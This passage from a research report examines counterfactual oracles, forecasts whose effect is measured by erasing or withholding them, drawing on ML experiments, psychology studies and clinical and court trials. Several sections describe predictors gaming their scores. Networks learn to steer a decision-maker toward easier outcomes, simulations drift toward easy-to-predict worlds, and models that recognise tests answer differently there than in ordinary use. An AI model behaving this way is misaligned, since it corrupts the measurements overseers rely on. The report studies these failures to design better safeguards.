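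The last substitute is for the operator to tell the system that a lottery will erase one answer in 1,000 and that only erased answers count toward its score, but never to erase any. No user loses an answer, but the operator cannot validate anything about the world in which an answer is erased because it never observes that world. The promise also provides no training, since every reward is zero. It could influence only a system that already understood the promise, cared about the score and knew from elsewhere what would happen if an answer were erased.

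Such a system would also have to believe the promise. If the lottery were real, the chance of no erasures in 50,000 answers would be about 2 × 10⁻²², so a system with access to the record would conclude that the operator was lying. A promised rate of one in a million would stay believable much longer, but even an honest operator would then score only one answer in a million.

### Imagined worlds that are easy to predict

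If nobody ever observes the unread world, the score for a prediction about it has to come from another source, such as the system's own simulation. Training could then favour worlds that are easy to predict, as Hudson and Treutlein feared. Under the counterfactual oracle's scoring rule, the average squared error includes the variance of F. The predictor can't reduce that variance in a real erasure, because the company's accounts supply F. If the system's own simulation supplies F, training can reduce the error by changing the simulation so that F varies less.

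Suppose the system has two ways to simulate a quarter in which nobody reads the forecast. In one, investors see a blank page and trade as usual, and earnings average 6 with a variance of 1. In the other, the exchange has closed, and earnings average 3 with a variance of 0.1. The lowest possible error in each case equals the variance, so if training adjusts the simulation as well as the answer, it will tend towards simulating the closed exchange. The system will then report 3, which is the best answer for that simulation.

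Heitzig, citing Krueger and colleagues (2020), mentions a preference for worlds that are easier to predict as one hidden goal a system might develop. To satisfy that preference in the real world, a system would have to influence people, but in an imagined world that nobody can check, it would only have to imagine something simpler.

The fixed training target in the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues blocks this route, because the system can't improve its score by moving to an easier world. But where the data don't settle the answer, it still depends on the prior, as it did when the system answered 5.1. A developer could instead freeze the simulation before training the answers, which would prevent further drift but preserve any bias already in it.

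Developers can also check whether the simulated quarters without forecasts vary much less than real quarters with them. If they do, the simulation may have drifted, but it may also be right, since forecasts can themselves make investors more excitable. A few real erasures would help distinguish the two explanations.

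## Experiments with trained models

### Twenty-six companies

In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated 26 fictional companies, including the one that earns 6 when nobody reads the forecast and 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. When the forecast is erased, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When it is published, each company earns 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast.

The predictor is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its input identifies the company in question, and its output is a profit figure. The network learns only from episodes in which its answer is erased, because the counterfactual oracle gets no reward when people read its answer. During training, the mean squared error falls to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones.

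The level at which the second error should settle follows by arithmetic from the rules. A fully trained network forecasts b for a company whose unread profit is b. Once that forecast is public, the company earns 0.7b + 0.6b = 1.3b, so the forecast is 0.3b too low and its squared error is 0.09b². The squares of the numbers from 0 to 25 average 212.5. If all the companies come up equally often, the mean squared error is

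0.09 × 212.5 ≈ 19.1.

Training on published forecasts would have the opposite result. The self-consistent forecast, 1.75b, has no error when people read it and a mean squared error of about 120 when they don't.

A network that starts by answering 0 for every company has a published error of about 104. If its forecasts then rise in step towards the unread profits, the published error falls steadily to 19, even though the network is learning to predict the world in which its forecasts go unread. An operator who saw only the published errors could easily conclude that it was slowly learning to predict the published world.

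The simulation confirms that the scoring rule works as the algebra predicts under ideal conditions, but it leaves out most of the possible problems. Erasing a forecast changes nothing else, since nobody in the simulation expects a forecast or reacts when one is missing. There are no rival predictors and no copies of the network. Each company earns exactly the same amount in every erasure, and the network only makes forecasts about companies it has already encountered. The network also has no information about its readers, so the simulation can't show how a system that understood them would behave.

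The graph of the results also counts only erased episodes, so it doesn't show how long training would take if erasures were rare.

### A network that steers a decision

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, trained networks that could raise their scores by influencing a simulated decision-maker. The decision-maker reads a network's predictions about eight possible actions and then picks one, favoring those that look best. Only the prediction about the chosen action is scored.

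A predictor can raise its expected score by understating how often the better action works. Suppose the decision-maker wants an outcome that follows action A half the time and action B a quarter of the time. If the predictor is honest, the decision-maker picks A, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it claims that A works only a fifth of the time, the decision-maker picks B, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

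Hudson let training account for how the predictions affected the decision-maker's choice. The networks became more accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson took networks that had already learned to steer and changed the training so that each update treated the decision as already made. This is close to training on historical data. The change reduced the steering, but more slowly and by less than making two predictions from the same network compete for accuracy did.

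Hudson warns that a model trained only on historical data might still start steering outcomes after deployment if it has learned that it can influence them. The experiment doesn't test this. It also doesn't hide any predictions, so it can't show whether a network has learned what would happen without them.

### Asking a language model to suppose something false

Today's AI forecasters are mostly language models. The easiest way to ask one about a world in which its prediction has no effect is to state that supposition in the prompt, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes. The model then has to reason from a premise despite having good evidence against it, since people usually read its answers.

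Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) a premise and asked whether one event causes another. When the premise agreed with what the models had learned in training, their answers were correct at least 90% of the time. When it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy eat his vegetables, accuracy was between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted what they had learned, such as that heavy rain makes deserts expand, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Training GPT-4o further on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90% but barely helped with contradictions.

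The models sometimes ignored the premise, and sometimes followed it so closely that they dropped other knowledge they needed. A model answering "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" has to give up the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Similarly, a model answering the question about the company has to give up the fact that investors read the forecast but keep everything else it knows about investors.

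Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, found a smaller gap over a wider range of problems. They gave 11 models logic puzzles from six datasets and told them to rely on the premises alone. Accuracy still averaged 72% when the puzzle fitted the models' knowledge and 58% when it conflicted with it. Longer chains of reasoning didn't widen the gap much, but negation did. The gap was over 30 points on two of the nine argument forms in their own dataset, both of which involve negated statements.

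They also found that asking the model first whether a conclusion was believable, and only then whether it followed, halved the overall gap to 7 points. By analogy, an operator might get better results by having the model acknowledge that people normally read its answers before asking it to suppose that they don't.

These results may overstate the difficulty for forecasts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. It is also probably easier to suppose that nobody read a report, which is common, than that rain makes deserts expand.

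Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report discouraging results in a study of forecasting itself, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They told nine models to answer 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus using only information available before January 2023. The models had probably seen the answers to 201 of the questions, which had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff. If the models could set aside what they knew, they should have done about equally well on both groups.

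The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It worked much better for business questions (91%) than for politics and geopolitics (33%), perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage. Models trained specifically to reason did worse than the others at ignoring what they knew. Reading their written reasoning would not have revealed the problem, because nearly 99% of it contained no reference to later events.

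The two groups in this comparison contain different questions, and the later ones may have been harder. To account for this, Li and colleagues compared the models on questions from the last three months of 2024, a period after GPT-5.1's training data ended but largely covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek's mean squared error on these questions was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204. On questions that were new to both, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21). So DeepSeek was probably using information it had been told to ignore.

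A predictor told to ignore its own influence could fail in the same partial way and give an answer between 6 and 10.5 for the company. It might not mention readers in its written reasoning, and people could detect the mistake only by withholding the forecast.

### Scoring forecasts of the past

Researchers usually test AI forecasters on questions that have already resolved, because new ones can take months or years to resolve. The model has to answer as if it were an earlier date. Its forecast can't affect the outcome, so it doesn't have to be withheld from anyone. For example, last year's accounts are final, so a forecast of them made today can't change them.

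As with the old accounts discussed earlier, success on such questions doesn't show whether a model will later allow for its own influence. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many test questions come from prediction markets, where people had been publishing forecasts for months. A model may have seen those forecasts in training or find them through a search engine, so a good score can reflect copying.

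Their main concern is that information about the outcomes leaks into these tests. Even the choice of questions can give an answer away. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be no. They found giveaways of this kind in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another.

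Search engines can also leak information from after the chosen date. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Some pages were misdated, and the ranking of others seemed to reflect what became important later. A model's stated training cut-off is also unreliable. GPT-4o, whose official cut-off was October 2023, responded that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November, but it gave the right date when the prompt gave its cut-off as November. Paleka and colleagues concede that the answer might have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing the meeting in October.

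A small leak of information about the outcome can improve a forecast's score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as moving the forecast part of the way towards the true outcome. Suppose a model with no leaked information would give a 40% chance to an event that then happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If a partly remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

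The usual check for leaks compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training data ended. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can raise false alarms. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cut-offs, and four of the models still did significantly better on the older questions in that set. Training data is legitimately more informative about the months just after it ends than about later ones, which produces the same pattern as a leak.

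One proposed test for leakage looks for a sudden jump in error at the training cut-off, since a model's background knowledge should fade gradually while its memory of outcomes stops there. Another compares the model with a similar one whose training ended earlier. Five models that had looked suspicious on the simple comparison showed no significant leakage at the cut-offs tested. Tests on past questions can therefore still be useful, but their scores need an outside reference point, such as the cut-off date or an earlier model.

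Even without leaks, the questions may not represent what users will ask. In the version of ForecastBench that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different bias. If a company shuts down early in 2025, few articles will mention it later in the year, so nobody is likely to write a question about its third-quarter revenue. Someone could reasonably have asked that question in 2024, and the answer would have been zero.

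Rare events have little effect on the usual score, average squared error. Suppose that half the questions are about events with a 50% chance and half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts the rare events perfectly but only guesses at the others has an average error of 0.125. Another gives every rare event a 5% chance but cuts its error on the others from 0.25 to 0.15. Its average is 0.099, so it ranks higher. A system could therefore rank first and still be useless at predicting rare events such as bank runs.

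Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that fixing these flaws would lower the published scores. They also found fewer obvious leaks in ForecastBench than in other datasets.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Tests on old questions have another weakness if the model can recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could tell which was which more than 70% of the time in all six models studied, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at detecting tests. An internal difference doesn't prove that a model acts on it, but Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models change their behaviour when they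 detect an evaluation.

A predictor that could recognise tests could forecast 6 in them and 10.5 in ordinary use, like the earlier predictor that could identify Fridays as the days its answers were erased. The erasure lottery is much less vulnerable to this than a separate set of test questions, because the draw happens after the model has answered and leaves no clue in the prompt. This protection is lost if the operator takes shortcuts, such as choosing the questions in advance and sending them from a special account. Old questions and artificial markets with volunteers are easier to recognise as tests, because they differ from ordinary use in many ways that an operator might not notice.

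### The missing experiment

Apart from the 26-company simulation, there seems to be no published experiment in which researchers asked a trained model to predict the world without its own answer and then checked the prediction against cases where the answer was actually erased. The language-model studies test false premises and old questions, but nobody in them reads a forecast and reacts to it. Hudson's decision-maker does react to the predictions, but always sees them. Heitzig offers proofs but no trained system. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues is also theoretical, and it gives only a list of requirements for the first stage of their system, which turns raw text into statements for the predictor to learn from.

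It is therefore unknown whether a language model told that nobody will read its forecast predicts the figure that would result if the forecast were actually erased. It is also unknown whether a model that learned to do this from erasures in one market would do it in another.

A first test could be run in a laboratory market with 40 rounds. Suppose the market behaves like the company, and earnings in rounds without a forecast average 6 with a standard deviation of 2. Twenty such rounds would give an average with a standard error of about 0.45, which is enough to distinguish a model that answers 6 from one that answers 7.8. A laboratory can erase half the forecasts instead of one in 1,000, so 40 rounds would provide the 20 without a forecast.

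## Experiments on people who expect an answer

Volunteers in a laboratory market would know that a forecast was due, unlike anyone in the 26-company simulation. Real investors ask for a forecast, wait for it, put off decisions and sometimes hire staff to act on it, and they notice if it doesn't arrive. An erasure removes the forecast's content but leaves all of this behavior in place.

A change in behaviour that comes from expecting an answer, whatever the answer says and whether or not it arrives, is an anticipation effect.

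### Two arrows into the company's earnings

A causal diagram of the company needs separate arrows for expecting and reading:

An answer is expected → earnings

The answer is read → earnings

The erasure lottery controls only the second arrow. Suppose investors set money aside to trade on the forecast and invest it even when no forecast comes, which adds 1 to earnings. Let A be 1 if they expect a forecast and 0 if they don't. Then

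F = 6 + A + U if the message M is blank;

F = 4.2 + 0.6M + U if investors expected a forecast and got one.

The second equation is unchanged, assuming it always described investors who were expecting something, but the first is different. Blanking the message in a quarter when investors expect a forecast gives average earnings of 7, compared with 6 in a world where investors never expected one.

A counterfactual oracle learns from erasures, so it answers 7. If the operator publishes that answer, the company earns 8.4. The forecasting service has then added 2.4, of which 1 comes from people expecting a forecast and 1.4 from their reading it. Anyone who took 7 to be the company's earnings without the service would miss the 1 that came from expectation.

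The twin network in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* can represent this if the actual company and its twin, whose prediction goes unread, share the variable A. The twin's earnings are then 6 + A + U and still don't depend on the answer.

The +1 is invented, and the real effect could be negative, because investors who hold back orders while they wait may never place them. If the effect were −1, the unread figure would be 5.

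The effect of expecting an answer may also depend on how often the lottery erases forecasts. If the effect is proportional to the chance that an answer will arrive, the company earns 6.999 after an erasure when the lottery erases one forecast in 1,000, but 6.5 in a laboratory market that erases half of them. Erasing more forecasts to collect data faster would therefore change the quantity being measured. An operator could try several rates and extrapolate to 100%, where nobody expects an answer. For example, earnings of 6.9 at a 10% rate and 6.5 at 50% lie on a line that reaches 6 at 100%. This estimate could be wrong, because the effect of real expectations may not be linear.

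### Students who would pay to wait

Psychologists have studied what people do before they get information they expect. This research starts from the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which someone who would make the same choice whether or not an event occurred should also make it without knowing whether it did.

Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, report the best-known apparent violation, from experiments Tversky and Shafir published in 1992. Students imagined that they had taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of the 67 who imagined passing, 54% said they would buy it, as did 57% of another 67 who imagined failing. A third group of 66 imagined that the result would come out a day after the offer expired. Only 32% of them said they would buy the holiday, and 61% said they would pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the offer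 open until they knew the result.

Tversky and Shafir suggest in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* that people may have a good reason to buy after either result, but a different reason for each, so they have no clear reason before they know the result. For example, a student who has passed may buy as a reward, while one who has failed may buy as consolation.

In a second problem, 98 students imagined that they had just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and said whether they would play it again. When they imagined having won, 69% said yes, and when they imagined having lost, 59% did. When they didn't know the outcome, 36% did.

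Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, repeated both problems with 890 people online. The holiday result held up, with a somewhat larger effect than in the original (0.30 against 0.22 on a standard scale of association). The gambling result did not hold up; its effect fell from 0.26 to 0.11, with a margin of error that included zero. *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (2020) also mentions earlier trouble replicating the gambling result.

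The cause is also disputed. In *Pragmatic Approach to Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bagassi and Macchi (2006) argue that uncertainty does not cause the effect in either problem, and that the wording introduces an irrelevant goal. In the holiday problem, this is the option of paying to find out the exam result. *A Quantum-Conceptual Explanation of Violations of Expected Utility in Economics* (2010) reports that when they removed that option and left the result unknown, the effect disappeared. If they are right, anticipation effects come from offering people a chance to find out, which is what a forecasting service does.

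Another experiment in the series bears on Heitzig's proposal to publish a range. Eighty people played prisoner's dilemmas for real money, each game against a different stranger. They cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know. Heitzig's simplest rule assumes that people respond to a range as they would to some figure inside it, but these players cooperated more often when they didn't know the other's choice than when they knew it, whichever choice it was.

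### Decisions that change because people waited

Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, studied what people decide after waiting for a fact. One group learned the fact at once and then decided. Another group could decide immediately or wait for the fact, and those who waited always learned the same thing as the first group. The last column of the table combines people who decided immediately with people who waited.

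| Decision | People | Learned the fact at once | Could wait for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register for a course with a less popular professor | 289 | 82% | 71% |
| Buy a cheap CD player despite a $90 repair bill | 202 | 91% | 55% |
| Approve a mortgage for someone with a $5,000 unpaid debt | 233 | 29% | 56% |
| Enter a raffle whose winner pays $30 for a cassette player | 45 | 57% | 23% |
| Accept $2 from a stranger who keeps $8 | 133 | 80% | 65% |

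The first three decisions were hypothetical and the last two were real, though the raffle involved very few people. In each case, people decided differently because of a fact that most would otherwise have ignored. Bastardi and Shafir think that people who have waited for a fact pay more attention to it, and infer from having waited that it must matter.

Variations on the CD player problem support this. When people waited only because the shops had already closed, 77% bought the player. The direction of the effect also depended on what people had feared or hoped to hear. Among those who waited to learn the size of the mortgage applicant's debt and were told it was $5,000, 72% approved the loan if the other possibility had been $25,000, but only 29% did if it had been $1,000.

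An investor who has waited a month for a forecast may react to it more strongly than one who comes across it by accident. If so, the effects of expecting the forecast and of reading it don't simply add up, because the first changes the second.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about erasures, since everyone who waited eventually got an answer. The closest match to an erasure is a version of the CD player problem, given to 243 people, in which nobody could find out about the repair bill before deciding. 74% of them bought the player, compared with 91% of those who knew they would have to pay. This result also counts against Bagassi and Macchi's explanation, at least for this problem, because there was no option to wait. However, these people knew from the start that no answer would come in time, while an investor facing an erasure expects one until the last moment.

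### The group that expects something and gets nothing

Bastardi and Shafir describe a classic experiment in which Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) gave children markers to play with. Some expected a reward for playing and got it, some got one unexpectedly, and some neither expected nor got one. Several weeks later, the children who had expected the reward used the markers less than the others did. Since the second group also got a reward, the difference came from expecting it. To have the right design, the experiment would need only one more group, children who expect a reward and get none, because they resemble investors after an erasure.

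Medical researchers have a design with all four groups, the balanced placebo design. Half the participants hear that they will receive a drug and half hear that they won't, and within each half only some actually receive it. For the company, the same design looks like this:

| | No forecast arrives | A forecast of 7 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect none | 6 | 7.4, if the effects simply add up |
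| Investors expect one | 7 | 8.4 |

If waiting gives a forecast extra weight, the 7.4 is too high. Only an experiment with unannounced forecasts could settle that.

In a related design, every patient receives the drug, but only some know when. A nurse gives it openly to one group, while a machine delivers it to the other through a drip that is already in place. The difference in benefit between the groups comes from knowing when the drug is given. This design only partly carries over to forecasts, because a drug can work on a patient who is unaware of it, but an investor who reads a forecast knows that she has read one.

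### Predictions that people believed came from an AI

None of the experiments described so far involved AI. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports a study whose participants believed that AI was involved. It used Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The prediction stays hidden until after the choice and nothing can change it, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking only Box B.

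In the first experiment, with 200 people, 41% of those who heard about an AI left the dollar behind, compared with 26% of those who heard that a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, with 601 people, the figures were 42% to 45% for the AI and 15% for a random device. Chatting first with a language model that claimed to be getting to know the participants made no difference.

Participants estimated about a 62% chance that the AI's prediction would match their choice, though nobody had told them anything about its accuracy. Those who left the dollar and those who took it gave similar estimates, so faith in the AI's accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The effect also occurred with human predictors. Another 303 people considered imaginary situations, such as whether to attend a second job interview after an employer had predicted their decision. Of these people, 27% chose the equivalent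 of one box when an AI had made the prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

Shafir and Tversky ran an experiment with Newcomb's problem in 1992, and 65% of the 40 participants took one box. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) denies that this was a genuine Newcomb problem, partly because the stakes were low and the participants did not have good grounds for trusting the predictor. This objection matters for decision theory but much less for this report, since investors may also trust a forecaster without good grounds.

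Naito and Shirado's results show that a prediction nobody has seen can change what people do, but not how much an erased forecast would. The hidden prediction determined what was in the box, so it affected how much money participants received, whereas an erased forecast doesn't determine a payoff. Participants also weren't waiting to read the prediction before choosing. No AI actually made a prediction, and in the first experiment the program always put the $3 in the box.

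### What a missing answer tells people

A missing answer can also influence people as a signal. But suppose half of the predictor's forecasts are low and half are high, and a lottery erases 1% of each. An investor who sees a blank page then learns nothing about the hidden forecast, which still has a 50% chance of being low.

Now suppose the operator also holds back a fifth of the remaining low forecasts, to avoid upsetting the market. A low forecast then goes missing 20.8% of the time and a high one still 1%, so the chance that a missing forecast was low is

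0.208 / (0.208 + 0.01) ≈ 95%.

Suspecting this is enough to change an investor's estimate. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the operator behaves this way, a blank page raises her estimate from 50% to 75%, even if the operator has never withheld an answer. A random erasure is uninformative only to people who believe it was random. An operator could convince them by having an outside body draw the number in public after the answer is locked away.

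When the operator chooses which answers to withhold, the predictor's output can also affect people through silence. If the operator withholds alarming answers, a predictor can cause a silence by computing an alarming answer, and the silence will worry people. If a lottery decides instead, nothing the predictor computes affects whether the page is blank.

### Hiding the silence

Operators have several ways to stop people from noticing an erasure, and each creates a different world for the predictor to learn about.

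The simplest option is to keep the result of the draw secret. Investors see that no forecast has come but can't tell whether it was erased or is just late, so some go on waiting. The predictor then learns what the company earns when investors spend the whole quarter expecting a forecast any day. That may be more or less than the 7 it earns when they know by the first morning that none will come. Without a public draw, more investors may also suspect that the silence was deliberate.

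The operator could send a dummy forecast instead, as a doctor gives a placebo, so that nobody is disappointed or reads anything into a blank. But unlike a sugar pill, which contains no drug, a dummy forecast changes earnings by itself, as the simple stand-in does. To reproduce the earnings of 7 under an ordinary erasure, the dummy would have to be about 4.67, rather than the 3 that matched the earnings of 6 in a silent world.

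Naito and Shirado's random wheel is a model for a different kind of dummy, one that people know is not a prediction. Their wheel condition kept the boxes and the secrecy and removed only the belief that something had predicted the participant's choice. An operator could announce that a random number will replace this quarter's forecast. Investors would still have a routine to follow and a number to look at, but no reason to trust the number. This would measure the effect of believing in the forecaster, which is only one part of expecting an answer.

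The third method is to ask the predictor secretly and seal the answer until the company publishes its accounts. Investors expect no answer, so the company earns 6. No user loses an answer, and the operator can score every question. But once a service is well known, it is difficult to keep investors from expecting forecasts, even about companies that nobody has asked about. Asking may also affect the person who asks. Bastardi and Shafir describe an experiment by Sherman (1980) in which students predicted whether they would agree to write an essay against their own views. Many said no, and the students who made predictions later agreed far less often than students who had made none. A manager who secretly asks about her own company's earnings could be affected in the same way before she gets an answer.

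*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* uses a planning world, so no real user has to go without an answer. But the investors in that world still expect one, so an accurate model would give 7 rather than 6. They might also be far more alarmed by the first blank screen than by the hundredth, and the planning world doesn't specify which one they see.

### Whether anticipation is a defect

Hidden answers are meant to stop a predictor from gaining by what it chooses to say, and an anticipation effect doesn't let it gain that way. In an erasure, the company earns 7 on average whether the hidden figure was 3, 7 or 100, so there is one best answer and no self-fulfilling alternative. Participants in Naito and Shirado's first experiment left the dollar behind without knowing what the AI had predicted, so a different prediction could not have changed their choice.

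Anticipation can still do harm. If depositors withdraw their money whenever a forecast about their bank is due, the service causes runs even if it publishes nothing. The operator is responsible for these runs because it decided to offer the service, and it can stop them by closing the service but not by changing the scoring rule.

The right number to compare with 8.4 depends on the decision. A board deciding whether to release this quarter's forecast should use 7, because investors are already waiting. If the board is instead deciding whether the company should have forecasts at all, it should use 6. An erasure lottery can supply the 7 but not the 6, so a predictor trained on it will give a figure for the second decision that is too high by the whole anticipation effect.

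The argument that anticipation is harmless assumes that people expect an answer but not a particular one. If investors can guess the figure, their guess works like a published forecast and the loop returns. The argument also assumes that earlier answers don't shape later expectations. Naito and Shirado's last experiment gives some reason to doubt this. In it, 201 people made the same choice five times and saw the AI's prediction after each round. When the AI always predicted one box, the share of people leaving the dollar behind stayed steady. When it always predicted two, the share fell to 31% by the last round, still twice the 15% seen with a random device. People couldn't see the current round's prediction when they chose, but the predictions they had already seen affected their choices. A predictor whose objective included later rounds could therefore use its published answers to change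 how people behave when an answer is missing.

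## Deployed systems whose forecasts were withheld

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran something close to an erasure lottery. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, or to require cash bail. Court staff calculated a risk score for every case, the Public Safety Assessment, which forecasts whether the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime before the case ends. They gave the judge a printout with the score and a recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit, and no score if it ended in an odd one.

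Last digits aren't strictly random, but only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew which would come next, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group. Imai, Jiang and colleagues analysed the first 1,891 cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Their counts give these percentages:

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
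| Released on a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Imai and colleagues conclude that showing the score had little overall effect. The largest relative difference, in violent crime, is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. So on average, a forecaster in Dane County hardly needs to specify whether anyone will read the forecast.

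The average may hide opposite effects on women and men. With the score, the share of cases in which the judge imposed a signature bond rose from 79% to 84% for women and fell from 74% to 72% for men. Imai and colleagues treat this pattern as only suggestive. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), reports that the judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, which makes a weak effect less surprising.

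### Where showing the forecast changed the outcome

A hospital trial in Taiwan found a clearer difference. An AI system read patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and estimated their risk of dying. For one group of patients, doctors received a report and warnings about those at high risk. For the other group, they received nothing from the system. The trial, reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024), included 15,965 patients and 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with alerts and 4.3% in the group without. The estimated reduction in the death rate was 17% (95% confidence interval 1% to 30%), and 31% among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms.

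The researchers also used the AI's estimates to sort the patients without alerts into risk groups. This let them compare the forecasts with deaths that occurred without a warning, which is how a counterfactual oracle is scored.

The choice of world matters a good deal for high-risk patients. If a patient has a 10% chance of dying when the doctor sees no warning, a 31% reduction in the death rate lowers that to about 7%. A model retrained on patients whose doctors saw warnings would learn the 7% risk and might stop flagging people who need help.

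Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a more extreme example of the effect a self-consistent score can have. A patient has a 50% risk of illness without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the assessed risk. A score of 30% could then be stable, because doctors would respond with partial treatment that brings the risk to 30%. The score would be accurate, but the patient would be three times as likely to fall ill as with full treatment.

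Some warnings have no effect. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports another randomized trial, of a system that looks for weakly pumping hearts. The death rate was 4.5% without the AI's report and 4.3% with it, not a significant difference. Doctors ordered heart scans for about 17% of patients in both groups, so there is little sign that they acted on the forecasts.

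*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a child protection trial in Northampton County that randomized whether supervisors saw a risk score. The trial ran for 14 months and covered 4,752 reports about children. Seeing the score led supervisors to arrange more foster care and other services for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a similar trial with 4,681 participants, which found fewer maltreatment-related hospital visits, including a 29% fall in child injuries.

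If forecasts matter mostly when they are alarming, most withheld forecasts reveal little about the influence of forecasts. In the Taiwan trial, about a tenth of patients had electrocardiograms that indicated enough risk to trigger an alert. Withholding the forecasts for 1,000 patients at random would therefore produce only about 100 cases in which a doctor did not receive a warning that would otherwise have been sent.

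### Forecasts that hospitals compute and store

Before showing doctors a new system's predictions, a hospital may run a silent trial, in which it tests the system on current patients and stores the predictions where no clinician can read them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For six months in 2024, a model predicted how long each of 1,052 admissions would last, and researchers compared its predictions with the actual stays. Hiding the predictions made sense because staff who saw them might have planned discharges to match.

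Silent trials show that old records can be an unreliable substitute for hidden forecasts. *The silent trial* reports on a model for patients with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidneys. Accuracy was measured as the probability that the model scores a random patient who has the outcome higher than one who doesn't, so guessing gets 0.50. The model got 0.90 on past data but 0.50 on current patients. After the researchers dealt with changes in the data and possible sources of bias, it got 0.85 in one silent trial and 0.91 in the next. Reactions to the forecasts can't explain the initial drop to 0.50, because nobody treating the patients had seen the forecasts.

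*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found 75 silent evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians had established about the same patients, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. Many of these trials therefore provide weaker evidence than their design allows about what happens when nobody reads the predictions.

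Even a perfect silent trial can't measure the effect of showing the forecasts. Suppose a silent system flags 100 patients and 30 of them die. Showing the flags might have saved anywhere from none to all 30 of them. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) explains that such data give only an upper limit on the deaths an alert could prevent, unless researchers add assumptions about how patients would respond. Showing the alerts could also change how many there are, since treating a patient after the first alert may prevent the second.

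Measuring a forecast's effect requires comparing cases where it is hidden with cases where it is shown, and software for this already exists. *DEPLOYR* (2023), a system for running models inside Stanford's medical records, can run a model silently, with its predictions hidden from staff, or show them predictions in randomly selected cases.

### What the readers already knew

The judge in the Dane County trial received a score in about half the cases, and so was familiar with the assessment even when the score was withheld. The trial therefore measured how a judge used to seeing scores decides without one, rather than how a court that had never had the assessment would decide. The judge may also apply lessons learned from the scores to cases without one, as a doctor may with held-out patients. This would make the two groups of cases more alike and could hide a real effect.

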